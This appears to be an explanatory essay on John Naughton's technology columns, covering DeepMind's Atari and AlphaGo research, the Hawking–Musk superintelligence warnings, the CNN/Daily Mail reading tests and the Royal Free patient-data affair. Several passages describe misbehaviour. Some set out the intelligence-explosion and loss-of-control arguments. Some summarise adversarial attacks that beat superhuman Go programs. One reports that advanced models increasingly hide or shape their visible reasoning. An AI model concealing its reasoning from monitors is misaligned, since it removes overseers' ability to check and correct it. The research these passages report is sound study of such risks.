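# John Naughton's early AI columns, 2015–2018: DeepMind, AlphaGo and the Hawking–Musk warnings

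## Naughton, DeepMind and the warnings from Hawking and Musk, 2014–2015

John Naughton is an Irish academic and journalist who has long written a weekly technology column for the Observer, a London Sunday newspaper. He began as an electrical engineer and taught for almost four decades at the Open University, Britain's distance-learning university, retiring in 2011 as professor of the public understanding of technology. By 2015 he was a senior research fellow at Cambridge and ran a programme for mid-career journalists at Wolfson College. His idea of what computers are for comes from Doug Engelbart, the American engineer who saw them as machines for augmenting human intellect. In a short essay, *When I Say "Bruno Latour" I Don't Mean "Banana Till"* (2015), Naughton calls himself an acolyte of Engelbart's and describes this augmentation as "power steering for the mind".

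Naughton's columns on artificial intelligence from 2015 to 2018 often return to DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. DeepMind became famous for AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. The columns also discuss the older question of whether machines could become far more capable than people and escape human control. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk put that question on front pages in 2014.

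### How DeepMind's first famous system learned

Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, said that the company would first "solve intelligence" and then apply the result to every other problem, according to the London Review of Books (2016). Its method was machine learning, which means building programs by fitting their behaviour to data instead of writing out the rules by hand, as earlier programmers had done.

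DeepMind mostly used neural networks, which consist of layers of simple connected units. Each unit adds up the numbers that reach it, giving more weight to some connections than to others, and passes a result to the next layer. The weights are random at first, and so is the output. In training, the program processes an example, measures how wrong its output was and slightly changes every weight to reduce the error. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* puts training at trillions of machine cycles, after which some systems match or beat human performance.

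Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The system isn't given correct answers. It acts, receives a score, and adjusts itself to score better next time. Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind combined this with a neural network in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), which made the company well known. Their program played 1980s arcade games such as Breakout and Space Invaders using only the pixels on the screen and the score.

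The network's job was to estimate a quantity called Q(s, a): the total future score that the player can expect after making joystick move a when the screen shows s. Most of the time the program made the move with the highest estimate, and now and then it made a random one, so as to stumble on things it had not tried. After each move it compared its estimate with

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the points it had just won, s′ is the new screen, the maximum runs over the moves a′ available there, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant points count for less. If the two figures differed, the program shifted the weights to bring the estimate closer. It also stored its past moves and trained on random samples from that store, a technique that Mnih and colleagues call experience replay.

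In a June 2015 column, Naughton wrote that the Atari system had learned by "watching", which is only half right. The screen was its only view of the game, but watching alone could not have taught it the value of its own moves. It learned by playing, badly at first, and keeping whatever raised the score.

Mnih and colleagues tried seven Atari games in 2013 and forty-nine in the version of the paper that *Nature* published in February 2015. They used the same design and training procedure throughout, but they trained a new network for each game, and a network trained on one game could not play another well, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out. Anyone who took the Atari result as a step towards general intelligence therefore had to base the case on the shared design and training procedure, because DeepMind had no single network that could play all forty-nine games.

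### The warnings, from May 2014 to January 2015

The public alarm began in the spring of 2014, when Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek used the film *Transcendence*, then in cinemas, as the occasion for an article about real AI. The Huffington Post carried a version on 19 April, according to Singularity Weblog's *The Hawking Fallacy Argued, A Personal Opinion* (2014). The better-known version, by Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014), appeared in the Independent on 1 May. Its headline named only Hawking, although Russell was the only AI researcher of the four.

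They wrote in the Independent that success in creating AI would be "the biggest event in human history", and that it "might also be the last, unless we learn how to avoid the risks". The nearest risk was weapons that pick their own targets, which armed forces were already considering. In the medium term AI might upset the economy, a point they took from *The Second Machine Age*, by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee. Further off, they saw no physical law that would stop people from building a machine that computes better than a brain, and such a machine could improve its own design. They argued that the short-run effect of AI depends on who controls it, while "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all". In much of the article they complain that hardly anyone outside four small non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the problem.

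Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, had invested in AI companies and told CNBC in June 2014 that he liked to keep an eye on the field. In August he recommended *Superintelligence*, a new book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", a remark that Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* quotes. In October he said of AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, "If I had to guess at what our biggest existential threat is ...", as The Conversation quoted him a week later. (Hürriyet Daily News' *Artificial intelligence threat* has "If I were to guess".) An existential threat, or existential risk, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

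The most widely repeated line from that talk was "With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon." Musk also made a policy proposal that is less often remembered, saying he was increasingly inclined to want national or international regulators "to make sure that we don't do something very foolish". ArtsJournal's *Why Elon Musk And Other Big Thinkers Are Worried About The Threat* quotes both remarks and notes how unwelcome the second was in Silicon Valley.

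Hawking's own most quoted sentence about AI comes from a BBC interview of 2 December 2014 about the new system that helped him to speak. The system used a modest form of machine learning to predict his next word from his past usage. Asked about AI more broadly, Hawking said, "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race." He said such a machine would "re-design itself at an ever increasing rate", and that people, limited by slow biological evolution, could not keep up.

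The open letter of January 2015 was much calmer. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark co-founded, published it under the title *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Hawking, Musk and DeepMind's founders signed it. The letter calls for more research on making AI systems reliable and beneficial, and includes the sentence "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". A researcher could sign it without believing that the kind of machine Hawking feared was near, so the signatures are weak evidence of how many experts shared his fear.

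### The argument underneath

None of these statements contains a long argument. The reasoning behind them goes back to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. He reasoned that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, the better machine could design one better still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

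The worry about controlling machines is older than the idea of an intelligence explosion. Wilks (2019) quotes Turing, who imagined in 1951 that people might keep thinking machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", but expected that humans would still feel "greatly humbled".

Good's definition guarantees that the machine can make some improvement. It does not guarantee that the improvements keep coming quickly. Bostrom's 2014 book deals with this gap by writing the speed of the process as a fraction:

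rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort going into the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. If the machine does nearly all the design work itself, that effort grows in step with its intelligence. If recalcitrance then stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel and intelligence grows at a steady rate. If it rises faster than that, each gain takes longer than the last and there is no explosion. Hawking's "ever increasing rate" thus assumes that improvements do not become too much harder to find, and in 2014 nobody had measured whether they do.

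Speed would not matter much if we could rely on a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work, to have sensible goals. Bostrom argues against relying on this in his best-known thought experiment. A superintelligence whose only goal is to make paper clips would have a reason, even without malice, to turn everything within reach, including people, into paper clips or the means of making them. Chen (2014) reports in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* that Bostrom meant the example to correct the habit of picturing such machines as unusually clever mathematicians. In Bostrom's view, we can infer from a machine's high intelligence how well it will pursue its goal, but almost nothing about what that goal is.

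AI researchers were divided. Two days after Hawking's interview, the computer scientist David Dowe wrote in *Is Stephen Hawking right?* (2014), carried by The Conversation, that he shared the concern. But much of his article was about machines that already existed, such as the share-trading programs that some people blame for the 1987 stock market crash, and he also pointed to power grids that shut down through computer error. He thought systems could run out of control without any machine deciding to take over, and that they might be hard to turn off. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, was more dismissive. In March 2015 he compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

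Ng's comparison is about timing and does not rebut Good's argument. It works only if people can expect plenty of notice. Dowe had already quoted Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the field, who wrote in 1967 that the arrival of real machine intelligence would be "a sudden occurrence", with perhaps a month between having no practical experience of it and facing all its dangers.

### What Naughton thought in 2015

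Naughton encountered these warnings through Bostrom and Good. A December 2016 column, which he excerpted on his blog, Memex, mentions Musk, but only in a list of technology executives whom Donald Trump had summoned to Trump Tower. It would be wrong to attribute to Naughton an opinion on Musk's "demon" remark or Hawking's statement to the BBC.

Naughton gave his own view at the start of 2015 in his essay for Edge, an online magazine that puts one question a year to a large group of scientists and writers. That year it asked what they thought about machines that think. Naughton's first complaint was that no such machines existed. He wanted to ask his computer whether Robert Nozick's theory of how the state evolves is an extreme case of network effects, and to get an answer about as good as an average graduate student's. But his dictation software transcribed the name of the French sociologist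 Bruno Latour as "Banana till". Search engines had become a workable aid to memory, he wrote, but were still "pretty dumb", and the moment when a computer could answer a question like his was "a long way off".

Naughton then turns to whether thinking machines should bother him and answers, "Probably." He cites Bostrom's image of a train that "might not pause or even decelerate at Humanville Station" and ends the essay with "He's right: I should be careful what I wish for."

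Naughton's complaint and his concession are consistent, because the complaint is about how far away such machines are and the concession is about what happens once they arrive. But he concedes a lot in a single closing line. Bostrom's image contains two claims, that human ability is no natural stopping point and that machines would pass it fast. The first is easy to accept, since pocket calculators passed human ability in arithmetic long ago. The second depends on recalcitrance, Bostrom's term for how hard it is to make a system more intelligent, and Naughton offers no reason for believing it.

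Naughton had reason to distrust his own sense of what machines cannot do. About a year earlier, in Memex's *Reflections on the revolution in automobiles*, he had admitted that a decade before he would "confidently" have called driving in a crowded city beyond the reach of computers. The economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane had said much the same in a 2004 book. Naughton wrote that Google's self-driving car had proved all three of them wrong.

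The danger Naughton described most vividly in the spring of 2015 did not depend on intelligent machines, and was closer to Dowe's than to Bostrom's. The US authorities wanted to extradite a trader from Hounslow, in west London, whom they accused of helping to cause the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell by about 6% and then rebounded. Naughton wrote in a column excerpted on Memex that either one man in his parents' house had caused the crash, or the authorities had no idea who had. In both cases, he argued, the world had come to depend on fragile systems that their own regulators could not understand.

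### Teaching a machine to read the Daily Mail

On 21 June 2015 Naughton wrote his column about DeepMind's latest research. He opened by joking that he had never expected to write that the Daily Mail "has finally done something useful for society". The newspaper had unintentionally provided training data.

A network that learns from examples needs many of them, each with its correct answer. Reading tests for computers had only hundreds of questions, because people had to write each one. In *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) noticed that CNN and the Daily Mail publish bullet-point summaries alongside their articles. Each bullet point restates part of the article in different words, so deleting one name from it creates a fill-in-the-blank question that a reader should be able to answer from the article.

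One of their items concerns Jeremy Clarkson, the television presenter whom the BBC dropped in March 2015. The article reports that the BBC producer whom Clarkson had allegedly struck would not press charges, and a later sentence adds that an investigation found Clarkson had attacked "producer Oisin Tymon". The network had to identify X in "Producer X will not press charges against Jeremy Clarkson, his lawyer says", and the answer is Oisin Tymon. Before the text reached the network, software replaced each name with a code, so that Clarkson became ent212 and Tymon ent193, and it reshuffled the codes every time the item came up.

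The codes were meant to stop a program from answering without using the article. Hermann and colleagues give the example of a headline about a high-tech bra that helps you beat breast X. A program trained on enough Daily Mail articles would fill in "cancer" without looking at the article, because the newspaper so often writes about things that beat cancer. With codes in place of names, the program can get the answer only from the article.

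Naughton's column mistakenly gives a figure of 10,000 articles, perhaps by dropping a digit. Hermann and colleagues collected 110,000 articles from CNN and 218,000 from the Daily Mail, which yielded roughly a million questions.

Their two best networks used a method called attention. The Attentive Reader weights each word of the article by its relevance to the question and bases its answer on the weighted total. The Impatient Reader rereads the article after every word of the question. When the researchers removed the effect of attention by making all the weights equal, accuracy on the CNN questions fell from 58.9% to 33.6%. The Impatient Reader was the most accurate, with 60.6% on CNN and 63.9% on the Daily Mail.

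A year later at Stanford, Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016) studied how much reading a score like that involves, in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*. They built a deliberately old-fashioned program that scored each candidate name on eight hand-written features, such as how often the name occurs and whether the words beside it match the words beside the blank. On the CNN data, it beat all of DeepMind's networks. Their simplified version of the Attentive Reader did better still.

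| System | CNN, % correct | Daily Mail, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the most frequent name | 27.9 | 22.7 |
| Match nearby words | 46.9 | 54.8 |
| Attentive Reader | 58.9 | 63.7 |
| Impatient Reader | 60.6 | 63.9 |
| Eight features, Chen and colleagues | 67.9 | 68.3 |
| Simplified network, Chen and colleagues | 73.6 | 76.6 |

The Stanford rows come from a slightly revised set of questions. DeepMind's best scores on that set were 63.8% for CNN and 69.0% for the Daily Mail, which leaves the ranking on CNN unchanged.

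The Clarkson question shows how a program can answer correctly without understanding the text. A person links the unnamed producer in the first sentence to the one named later. A program can get the answer, without knowing what a charge or a lawyer is, just by matching the word "producer", which comes straight before both the blank in the question and ent193 in the article. Matching neighbouring words in this way was the most valuable of the eight features. Without it, accuracy on the CNN development questions dropped from 67.1% to 60.5%. Chen and colleagues concluded that the systems were mostly extracting a fact from a single sentence, and that errors in preparing the data had spoiled most of the last fifth of the questions for any reader.

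Naughton could not have known this in June 2015, and Hermann and colleagues were candid about the limits of their networks. They estimated that 30% of the questions needed complex inference and another 10% were ambiguous or unanswerable, and noted that their best scores, about 60%, matched the remaining share. There was a further clue in their own table, where crude word-matching came within ten points of the best network on the Daily Mail. The headline on Naughton's blog was "Learning to read", but the network had learned to pick the right code from the couple of dozen in an article, and it was wrong more than a third of the time.

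### Jobs

Naughton said more about work. In May 2015, around the time of a column on the "new machine age", he heard Michael Osborne of Oxford present his study with Carl Frey of which occupations computers could take over. Naughton wrote on Memex that automation had once replaced routine manual tasks and was now moving into thinking work, perhaps too fast for people to find new jobs. He insisted that the outcome was political, since the owners of capital would decide what to automate, and he was astonished that the British election campaign that spring had ignored the subject. On 26 February 2017 his column applauded Bill Gates's proposal to tax robots as governments tax workers. The Economist objected that a robot is a capital investment and that taxing investment makes people poorer, though it allowed that automation might require sharing out the wealth of the most dominant firms. Naughton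 picked up on the "might" and replied on Memex that such redistribution was never going to happen, whereas a robot tax was something "even the dumbest government can organise".

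## AlphaGo and the machine-learning boom, 2016

On Sunday 31 January 2016 Naughton wrote about AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. Silver and Hassabis (2016) had announced it four days earlier in *AlphaGo*, a post on Google's research blog. The previous October the program had beaten Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to nil in formal play, though Fan Hui won two of the five faster, informal games. Naughton called the formal win "an extraordinary breakthrough" in the column, which he excerpted on Memex as *So where do we 'Go' from here?*

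Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* was less enthusiastic, and found no "genuinely novel insights or breakthroughs" in AlphaGo's algorithms. The two verdicts are compatible because, although most of the parts were years old, the program DeepMind built from them won 494 of its 495 games against the best existing Go software.

In Go, two players take turns to place stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. They capture enemy stones by surrounding them, and each tries to control more of the board than the other. Naughton explained the game's difficulty for computers by its size, since Go has more possible positions than the universe has atoms. That is true, but it can't be the whole explanation. A player has about 35 legal moves per turn in chess and a game lasts about 80 turns, which makes roughly 10^123 possible games. That is also far more than the number of atoms, yet IBM's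 Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. (The figure for Go, with 250 moves and 150 turns, is about 10^360.)

Chess programs look a limited number of moves ahead and then score the position with a formula. People can write such a formula for chess because the piece count is a good guide to who is winning. Nobody had managed to write a good one for Go.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, used neural networks in place of the missing formula. They began with a policy network, which assigns a probability to each legal move in a board position. They trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs and professionals on an internet server, adjusting it to favour the move the human had made. It learned to predict that move 57% of the time, compared with 44%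 for the best earlier program. They then had a copy of the network play against older versions of itself and adjusted it towards the moves that won. After a day, the copy beat the original network in more than 80% of games.

The value network takes a position and estimates the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. DeepMind's first attempt to train it failed because the network memorised the complete human games it was trained on, in which successive positions differ by a single stone and share the same result. Its error on unfamiliar games was about twice its error on the training games. The researchers solved this by generating 30 million games of self-play and training the network on one position from each.

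Tree search, which means choosing a move by exploring the sequences of moves that could follow, joins the networks together. AlphaGo runs many simulations from the current position. At each step of a simulation it follows the move a with the highest total of

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) ÷ (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average result of the simulations that tried this move in position s. P is the policy network's probability for the move, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N(s) is the total number of visits to all the moves from that position. The constant c was 5 in the match against Fan Hui. The second term gives a bonus to moves with a high P that the search has rarely tried.

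When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, AlphaGo scores it in two ways. The value network gives an estimate v. A much cruder program, which needs two millionths of a second per move, also plays the game out to the end, with a result z of +1 or −1. The score is

V = (1 − λ) · v + λ · z

and DeepMind set λ to 0.5, so both count equally.

Suppose the search has made 100 visits. Move A has a probability of 0.4, 79 visits and an average result of 0.30. Move B has a probability of 0.1, 9 visits and an average of 0.20. The other 12 visits went to other moves. A's bonus is 5 × 0.4 × 10 ÷ 80 = 0.25, for a total of 0.55. B's is 5 × 0.1 × 10 ÷ 10 = 0.50, for a total of 0.70, so the search tries B next even though A has the higher average. If the value network rates the new position at 0.6 but the playout ends in a loss, the score is 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.2, and B's average drops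 to 0.16. B's total is now about 0.62, still higher than A's, so B gets another visit. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, because a few unusual results can distort an average more easily than a count.

Silver and colleagues measured what each part added by rating versions of the program on the Elo scale, where a 230-point lead means winning about 79% of games. AlphaGo scored 2416 when it judged positions by playouts alone, 2177 with the value network alone, and 2890 with both. They found that the search worked better with the policy network that imitated people than with the stronger one that had improved by self-play, presumably because people consider a wider range of good moves. The self-play network was useful mainly for generating games to train the value network.

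### From Lee Sedol to AlphaGo Zero

An improved AlphaGo played Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the strongest players in the world, in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016 and won four games to one. According to *Learning to Play*, specialists in computer games had thought even grandmaster-level play was at least ten years away.

AlphaGo's famous move 37 in the second game astonished Lee and the commentators. DeepMind's team later found that the policy network, which imitated human play, had put the probability of a human playing there at about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo's search led it to choose the move anyway. Lee's own famous move was the 78th of the fourth game, the only one he won. It became known as the Touch of God, and the London Review of Books described it as a moment of "apparently inexplicable intuition".

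AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the leading Chinese player, in 2017. That October DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which learned only from the rules and its own games. A single network replaced the separate policy and value networks, and the program no longer used playouts. After three days of training it won 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated Lee. Its good judgement could not have been copied from human players, as a sceptic could have said of the earlier AlphaGo, which had learned from 30 million positions in human games.

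### Naughton on machine intuition

In January 2016, Naughton was struck that neither AlphaGo nor its makers could explain its moves. He thought its expert play at a very hard game resembled human intuition, in which we know something without being able to say how. But people's intuitions are sometimes wrong, so we ask for reasons before we rely on them. A program that can't give reasons is harmless enough when it plays Go, but Naughton worried about what would happen when the same methods were used outside games.

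AlphaGo's choice of a move can be partly explained, much as a human player might explain one by saying "if I go here you'll go there, and then I'm ahead". For one move in an informal game against Fan Hui, Silver and colleagues published the value network's estimate for each possible move, the results of the playouts, the policy network's probabilities, the share of simulations each move received, and the continuation AlphaGo expected. Fan Hui answered with a different move, but said after the game that he preferred the one AlphaGo had predicted.

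The explanation stops at the value network. An engineer can read every weight in it and repeat every multiplication, but still be unable to explain, in terms that a Go player would recognise, why one position is worth 0.6 and another 0.4. So AlphaGo could not state reasons, but DeepMind could inspect all of its computation. A professional player can usually say something about why a move is good, but nobody can inspect the player's brain and rerun the judgement. This difference matters for Naughton's conclusion, because researchers can work on a computation that they can inspect.

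The comparison with intuition is more accurate, but only for part of the program. In March 2016 an essay in Quanta Magazine likewise credited AlphaGo's developers with capturing "something very like that intuitive sense" of a good position. But the policy network playing by itself, without search, was rated at only 1517, well below the best older Go programs. Expert play came from combining quick judgement with extensive explicit search, and the search is the part that people can follow.

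Naughton's historical example doesn't fit. He took Isaac Newton's phrase "Hypotheses non fingo", or "I feign no hypotheses", as the remark of someone who simply knew. Newton wrote it about gravity in 1713, in an essay added to the second edition of the *Principia*. He had given several hundred pages of reasons for his claims, and had shown by mathematics and astronomical observation how gravity behaves. But he had not found its cause, and he refused to make up one that he could not derive from the evidence.

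Read correctly, the phrase suggests an objection to Naughton. People accepted Newton's law without knowing its cause because its predictions kept coming true, and we might trust an unexplained program for the same reason. AlphaGo had a superb record, but whether that is enough to justify trusting it is an open question.

### When a good record misleads

The best evidence that it isn't comes from Go itself. DeepMind never released AlphaGo, but volunteers built KataGo, a free program that learns by self-play in much the same way and is far stronger than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang et al., 2022) describes a second program trained solely to beat KataGo. The attacker plays badly by normal standards. It lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds and captures the ring, and KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late.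 The attacker won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo. One of the researchers, a good Go player, learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

The weakness proved very hard to remove. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three remedies:

- KataGo's own developer had added positions from the attack to its training. The program stopped losing to the original attacker, but newly trained ones beat it again. One of them won 91% of games by a different method, in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing.
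- The researchers put an attacker and a defender through nine rounds of training against each other. A fresh attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, then won 81% of its games.
- They built a program around a different type of neural network. It fell for the ring as well.

This strongly supports Naughton's third step. KataGo's assessments of which stones are safe are almost always right but absurdly wrong in one family of positions, and years of victories had not exposed the fault. The case also shows how reasons help people teach each other. Tseng and colleagues point out that a person who understands the attack can easily tell a novice how to defend against it. The novice needs only one explanation, whereas KataGo had a large number of examples and still did not learn a rule that covered the next variation.

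Other research weakens the idea that the reasons are out of reach. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues studied AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero that also learned chess. They looked for patterns of activity inside the network that go with a particular plan, and kept a pattern only if it was missing from records of human games and another program could learn from it. They turned these patterns into chess puzzles and gave them to four top grandmasters. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, all four were better at finding its moves. In one position, most players would capture on the side of the board where the fighting is, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the other side.

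The test involved only four players, and it measured their agreement with AlphaZero, so a shared mistake would have counted as a success. The grandmasters also did much of the explaining themselves, since the researchers gave them examples and left them to work out the idea. Still, they reported that they understood the plans, and they grasped some of AlphaZero's reasons even though it could not have explained them.

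### Reasons outside games

Naughton assumed that a stated reason protects us from a bad intuition, but it does so only if it is the real reason, and people are also unreliable at identifying their real reasons. In a well-known experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, and said they chose it for its quality.

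In mathematics we can check the reasons without asking where they came from. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the communities around Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, so nobody has to trust Claude's intuition. This is the best answer so far to Naughton's worry, but it depends on having an exact statement to prove and fixed rules for proving it, and a doctor deciding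 whether a patient is getting worse has neither. Even in mathematics, people may not be able to understand a proof that a computer can check.

For most other work, the nearest thing to a reason is the text that current AI models write as they work through a problem. AlphaGo produced nothing like it, and for a while it looked as if machines had begun to explain themselves. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without any visible reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. People use these general-purpose systems for office work and programming, so the situation Naughton worried about has arrived. He was wrong to treat the lack of reasons as a fixed property of such machines, since it varies with how people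 build and study them, but the recent trend is in the direction he feared.

### Google's ethics committee

If a machine can't justify its decisions, it matters a good deal who supervises the company that owns it. DeepMind's founders had reportedly made an ethics committee a condition of the sale to Google in 2014. Naughton was rightly sceptical about it. Google did not say who sat on the committee or what it discussed. In October 2017 DeepMind set up a research unit on ethics and society, with outside advisers, but the unit had no power over Google. In spring 2019 Google announced a separate outside council on AI, then scrapped it about a week later after staff protested against one member. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that DeepMind had failed in a long attempt to win more independence, and that a board mostly of senior Google executives would oversee the ethics of its work.

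In April 2016, Naughton wrote in *The next Brain Drain*, an entry on Memex, that Google's ownership seemed to be starting to limit what Hassabis, whom he admired, felt free to say. The entry discussed an Economist article about companies hiring AI researchers away from universities. Uber alone had taken 40 of the 140 staff of a robotics centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Naughton asked who would do basic research if the people who should train the next generation had left universities, and what would happen to the free exchange of ideas once patents and trade secrets restricted access to the work. He also thought companies had traditionally cared little about ethics or open enquiry.

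DeepMind's Go research was a poor example of his point about the exchange of ideas. The company described its methods in *Nature* in enough detail for outsiders to build KataGo and a similar free program for chess. This gave Wang and colleagues a superhuman program to attack. They could not have attacked AlphaGo in the same way, because DeepMind kept it inside the company.

### Siri, the deep-fat fryer and dataism

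In *Will we ever really talk with the machines?*, published on 6 March 2016, three days before the match in Seoul began, Naughton (2016) described giving orders to Siri, the assistant on his iPhone. It could report the weather, and when he told it to text James, it asked what he wanted to say. He wrote that this was "not exactly Socratic dialogue", and that Siri "loses its nerve" when asked about the meaning of life. (He also expanded the name as Speech Interpretation and Recognition Interface, a phrase someone made up to fit the letters. Siri is a Norwegian woman's name that one of the product's founders liked.) The column is a useful corrective to the news from Seoul, because the program that could beat Lee Sedol could not have held a conversation either.

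By autumn the excitement had spread well beyond games. In *Deep-fat data frying*, his column of 16 October, Naughton called machine learning "the tech craze du jour". Investors were putting billions of dollars into it, any student with a doctorate in it could expect a choice of jobs, and Stanford's course on the subject was among the university's most popular. He called it the "magic sauce" that lets Amazon guess what you might buy and Netflix what you might watch. He wrote that outsiders found it impenetrable "and therefore intimidating".

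The blog title echoes *Deep-Fried Data*, a talk the programmer Maciej Cegłowski had given at the Library of Congress the month before. Cegłowski compared machine learning to a deep fryer, which seems to work on anything you drop into it, and wanted people to ask what had gone in. DeepMind's failed value network is a good example. The researchers used a sound method and real games, but they chose the positions badly, so the network learned the wrong thing.

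The word "impenetrable" covers two problems. Most readers could not follow the mathematics of machine learning, and a course like Stanford's would cure that. It would not tell them why a trained network had made a particular decision, which DeepMind's own engineers could not say about AlphaGo. The craze made the second problem more pressing, because the decisions now affected people who had not agreed to play. Naughton put the matter in legal terms in the title of his column of 4 December, *How do you throw the book at an algorithm?*

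Naughton's most sweeping column of the year, on 28 August, was about liberal democracy. It began with Francis Fukuyama's argument, in a 1989 essay, that the collapse of communism would leave liberal democracy as the final form of government. Naughton thought this had been "a bold, but not implausible, claim at the time", but that Fukuyama could not have foreseen a new challenger. Democracy Digest's *The latest threat to liberal democracy* identifies the challenger as dataism. The historian Yuval Noah Harari popularised the word, which the columnist David Brooks had used in the New York Times in 2013. Harari uses it to mean the belief that everything, including human beings, is fundamentally a data-processing system. Elections and markets are both based on the assumption that individuals are the best judges of what they want. Harari argues that if a program with enough data could predict people's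 choices better than they can themselves, they might start letting it choose for them.

Netflix's suggestions are a weak case of this, since viewers can ignore them. But the argument moves quickly from prediction to authority. Correctly predicting which party someone will vote for doesn't give a program the right to cast that vote, any more than it would give a pollster with a perfect record that right. People would have to hand over that authority, or someone would have to take it from them.

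## DeepMind and the Royal Free patient records, 2015–2017

On 9 July 2017 Naughton turned from how DeepMind's programs make decisions to how the company obtained data about people. The Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust had sent DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million identifiable patients. On 3 July the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, had ruled that the trust broke the Data Protection Act.

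### The agreement and the transfer

University College London had been developing a system to spot acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. That project ended in 2015, and that July clinicians at the Royal Free approached DeepMind about building a new system.

The most detailed account of what followed is *Andrew Prismall v Google UK Limited & Anor* (Williams, 2023), a High Court judgment on a later claim by patients. The judge, Heather Williams, drew heavily on written evidence from Cían Hughes, a doctor who had played a central part in developing the app. The case never reached trial, so nobody cross-examined him.

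Google UK and the Royal Free signed an information sharing agreement on 29 September 2015. It covered kidney alerts, but also "detection, diagnosis and decision support" across a range of illnesses and organs, under the name Patient Rescue. In October the Royal Free redirected to DeepMind a live data feed that had been going to University College London, and sent up to four years of older records in one batch. *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms* (Powles and Hodson, 2017) says data began to flow on 18 November, and Naughton's column likewise puts the transfer four months after the hospital's approach.

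The feed carried a message whenever a patient arrived, moved, left or had certain tests. A message could include the patient's name, address, date of birth, ethnic origin and test results, and sometimes a clinician's notes. DeepMind kept the records in a rented, locked part of a British data centre, and only a few of its staff could reach the servers. Nobody told the patients or gave them a chance to opt out.

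### What Streams did

Streams was a phone app that alerted Royal Free clinicians to signs of acute kidney injury. It relied on a formula that NHS England had published in 2014 for use across the country. The formula uses creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail:

ratio = latest creatinine ÷ baseline creatinine

The baseline comes from the patient's results over the past year. A ratio of 1.5 or more triggers an alert, and ratios of 2 and 3 mark more severe stages. A patient whose creatinine is usually 80 micromoles per litre and is 130 today has a ratio of about 1.6, so the clinician's phone receives an alert. A smaller rise can also trigger an alert if it happens within 48 hours.

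None of this is artificial intelligence, as Hughes confirmed. The alert also needs very little data, at most a year of creatinine results. The other records were for the app's second function, showing clinicians a patient's history without making them search several hospital systems.

The argument for loading everyone's history is that a hospital can't know who will arrive with failing kidneys. Powles and Hodson reply that the same argument would justify giving DeepMind the records of every patient in the NHS. The Royal Free itself said that kidney injury affects more than one in six inpatients, so most of the people in the data might never need the app. Some had already died.

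On 27 October 2015 DeepMind asked an NHS research ethics committee to approve a project on "using machine learning to improve prediction of acute kidney injury", and the committee agreed two weeks later. DeepMind says that this approval was for Patient Rescue, which it never pursued, and that it used Royal Free data only for Streams. Williams found nothing to contradict that. In 2019 DeepMind published a paper in *Nature* on a program for predicting kidney injury, which it had trained on records from the US Department of Veterans Affairs.

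### How the deal became public

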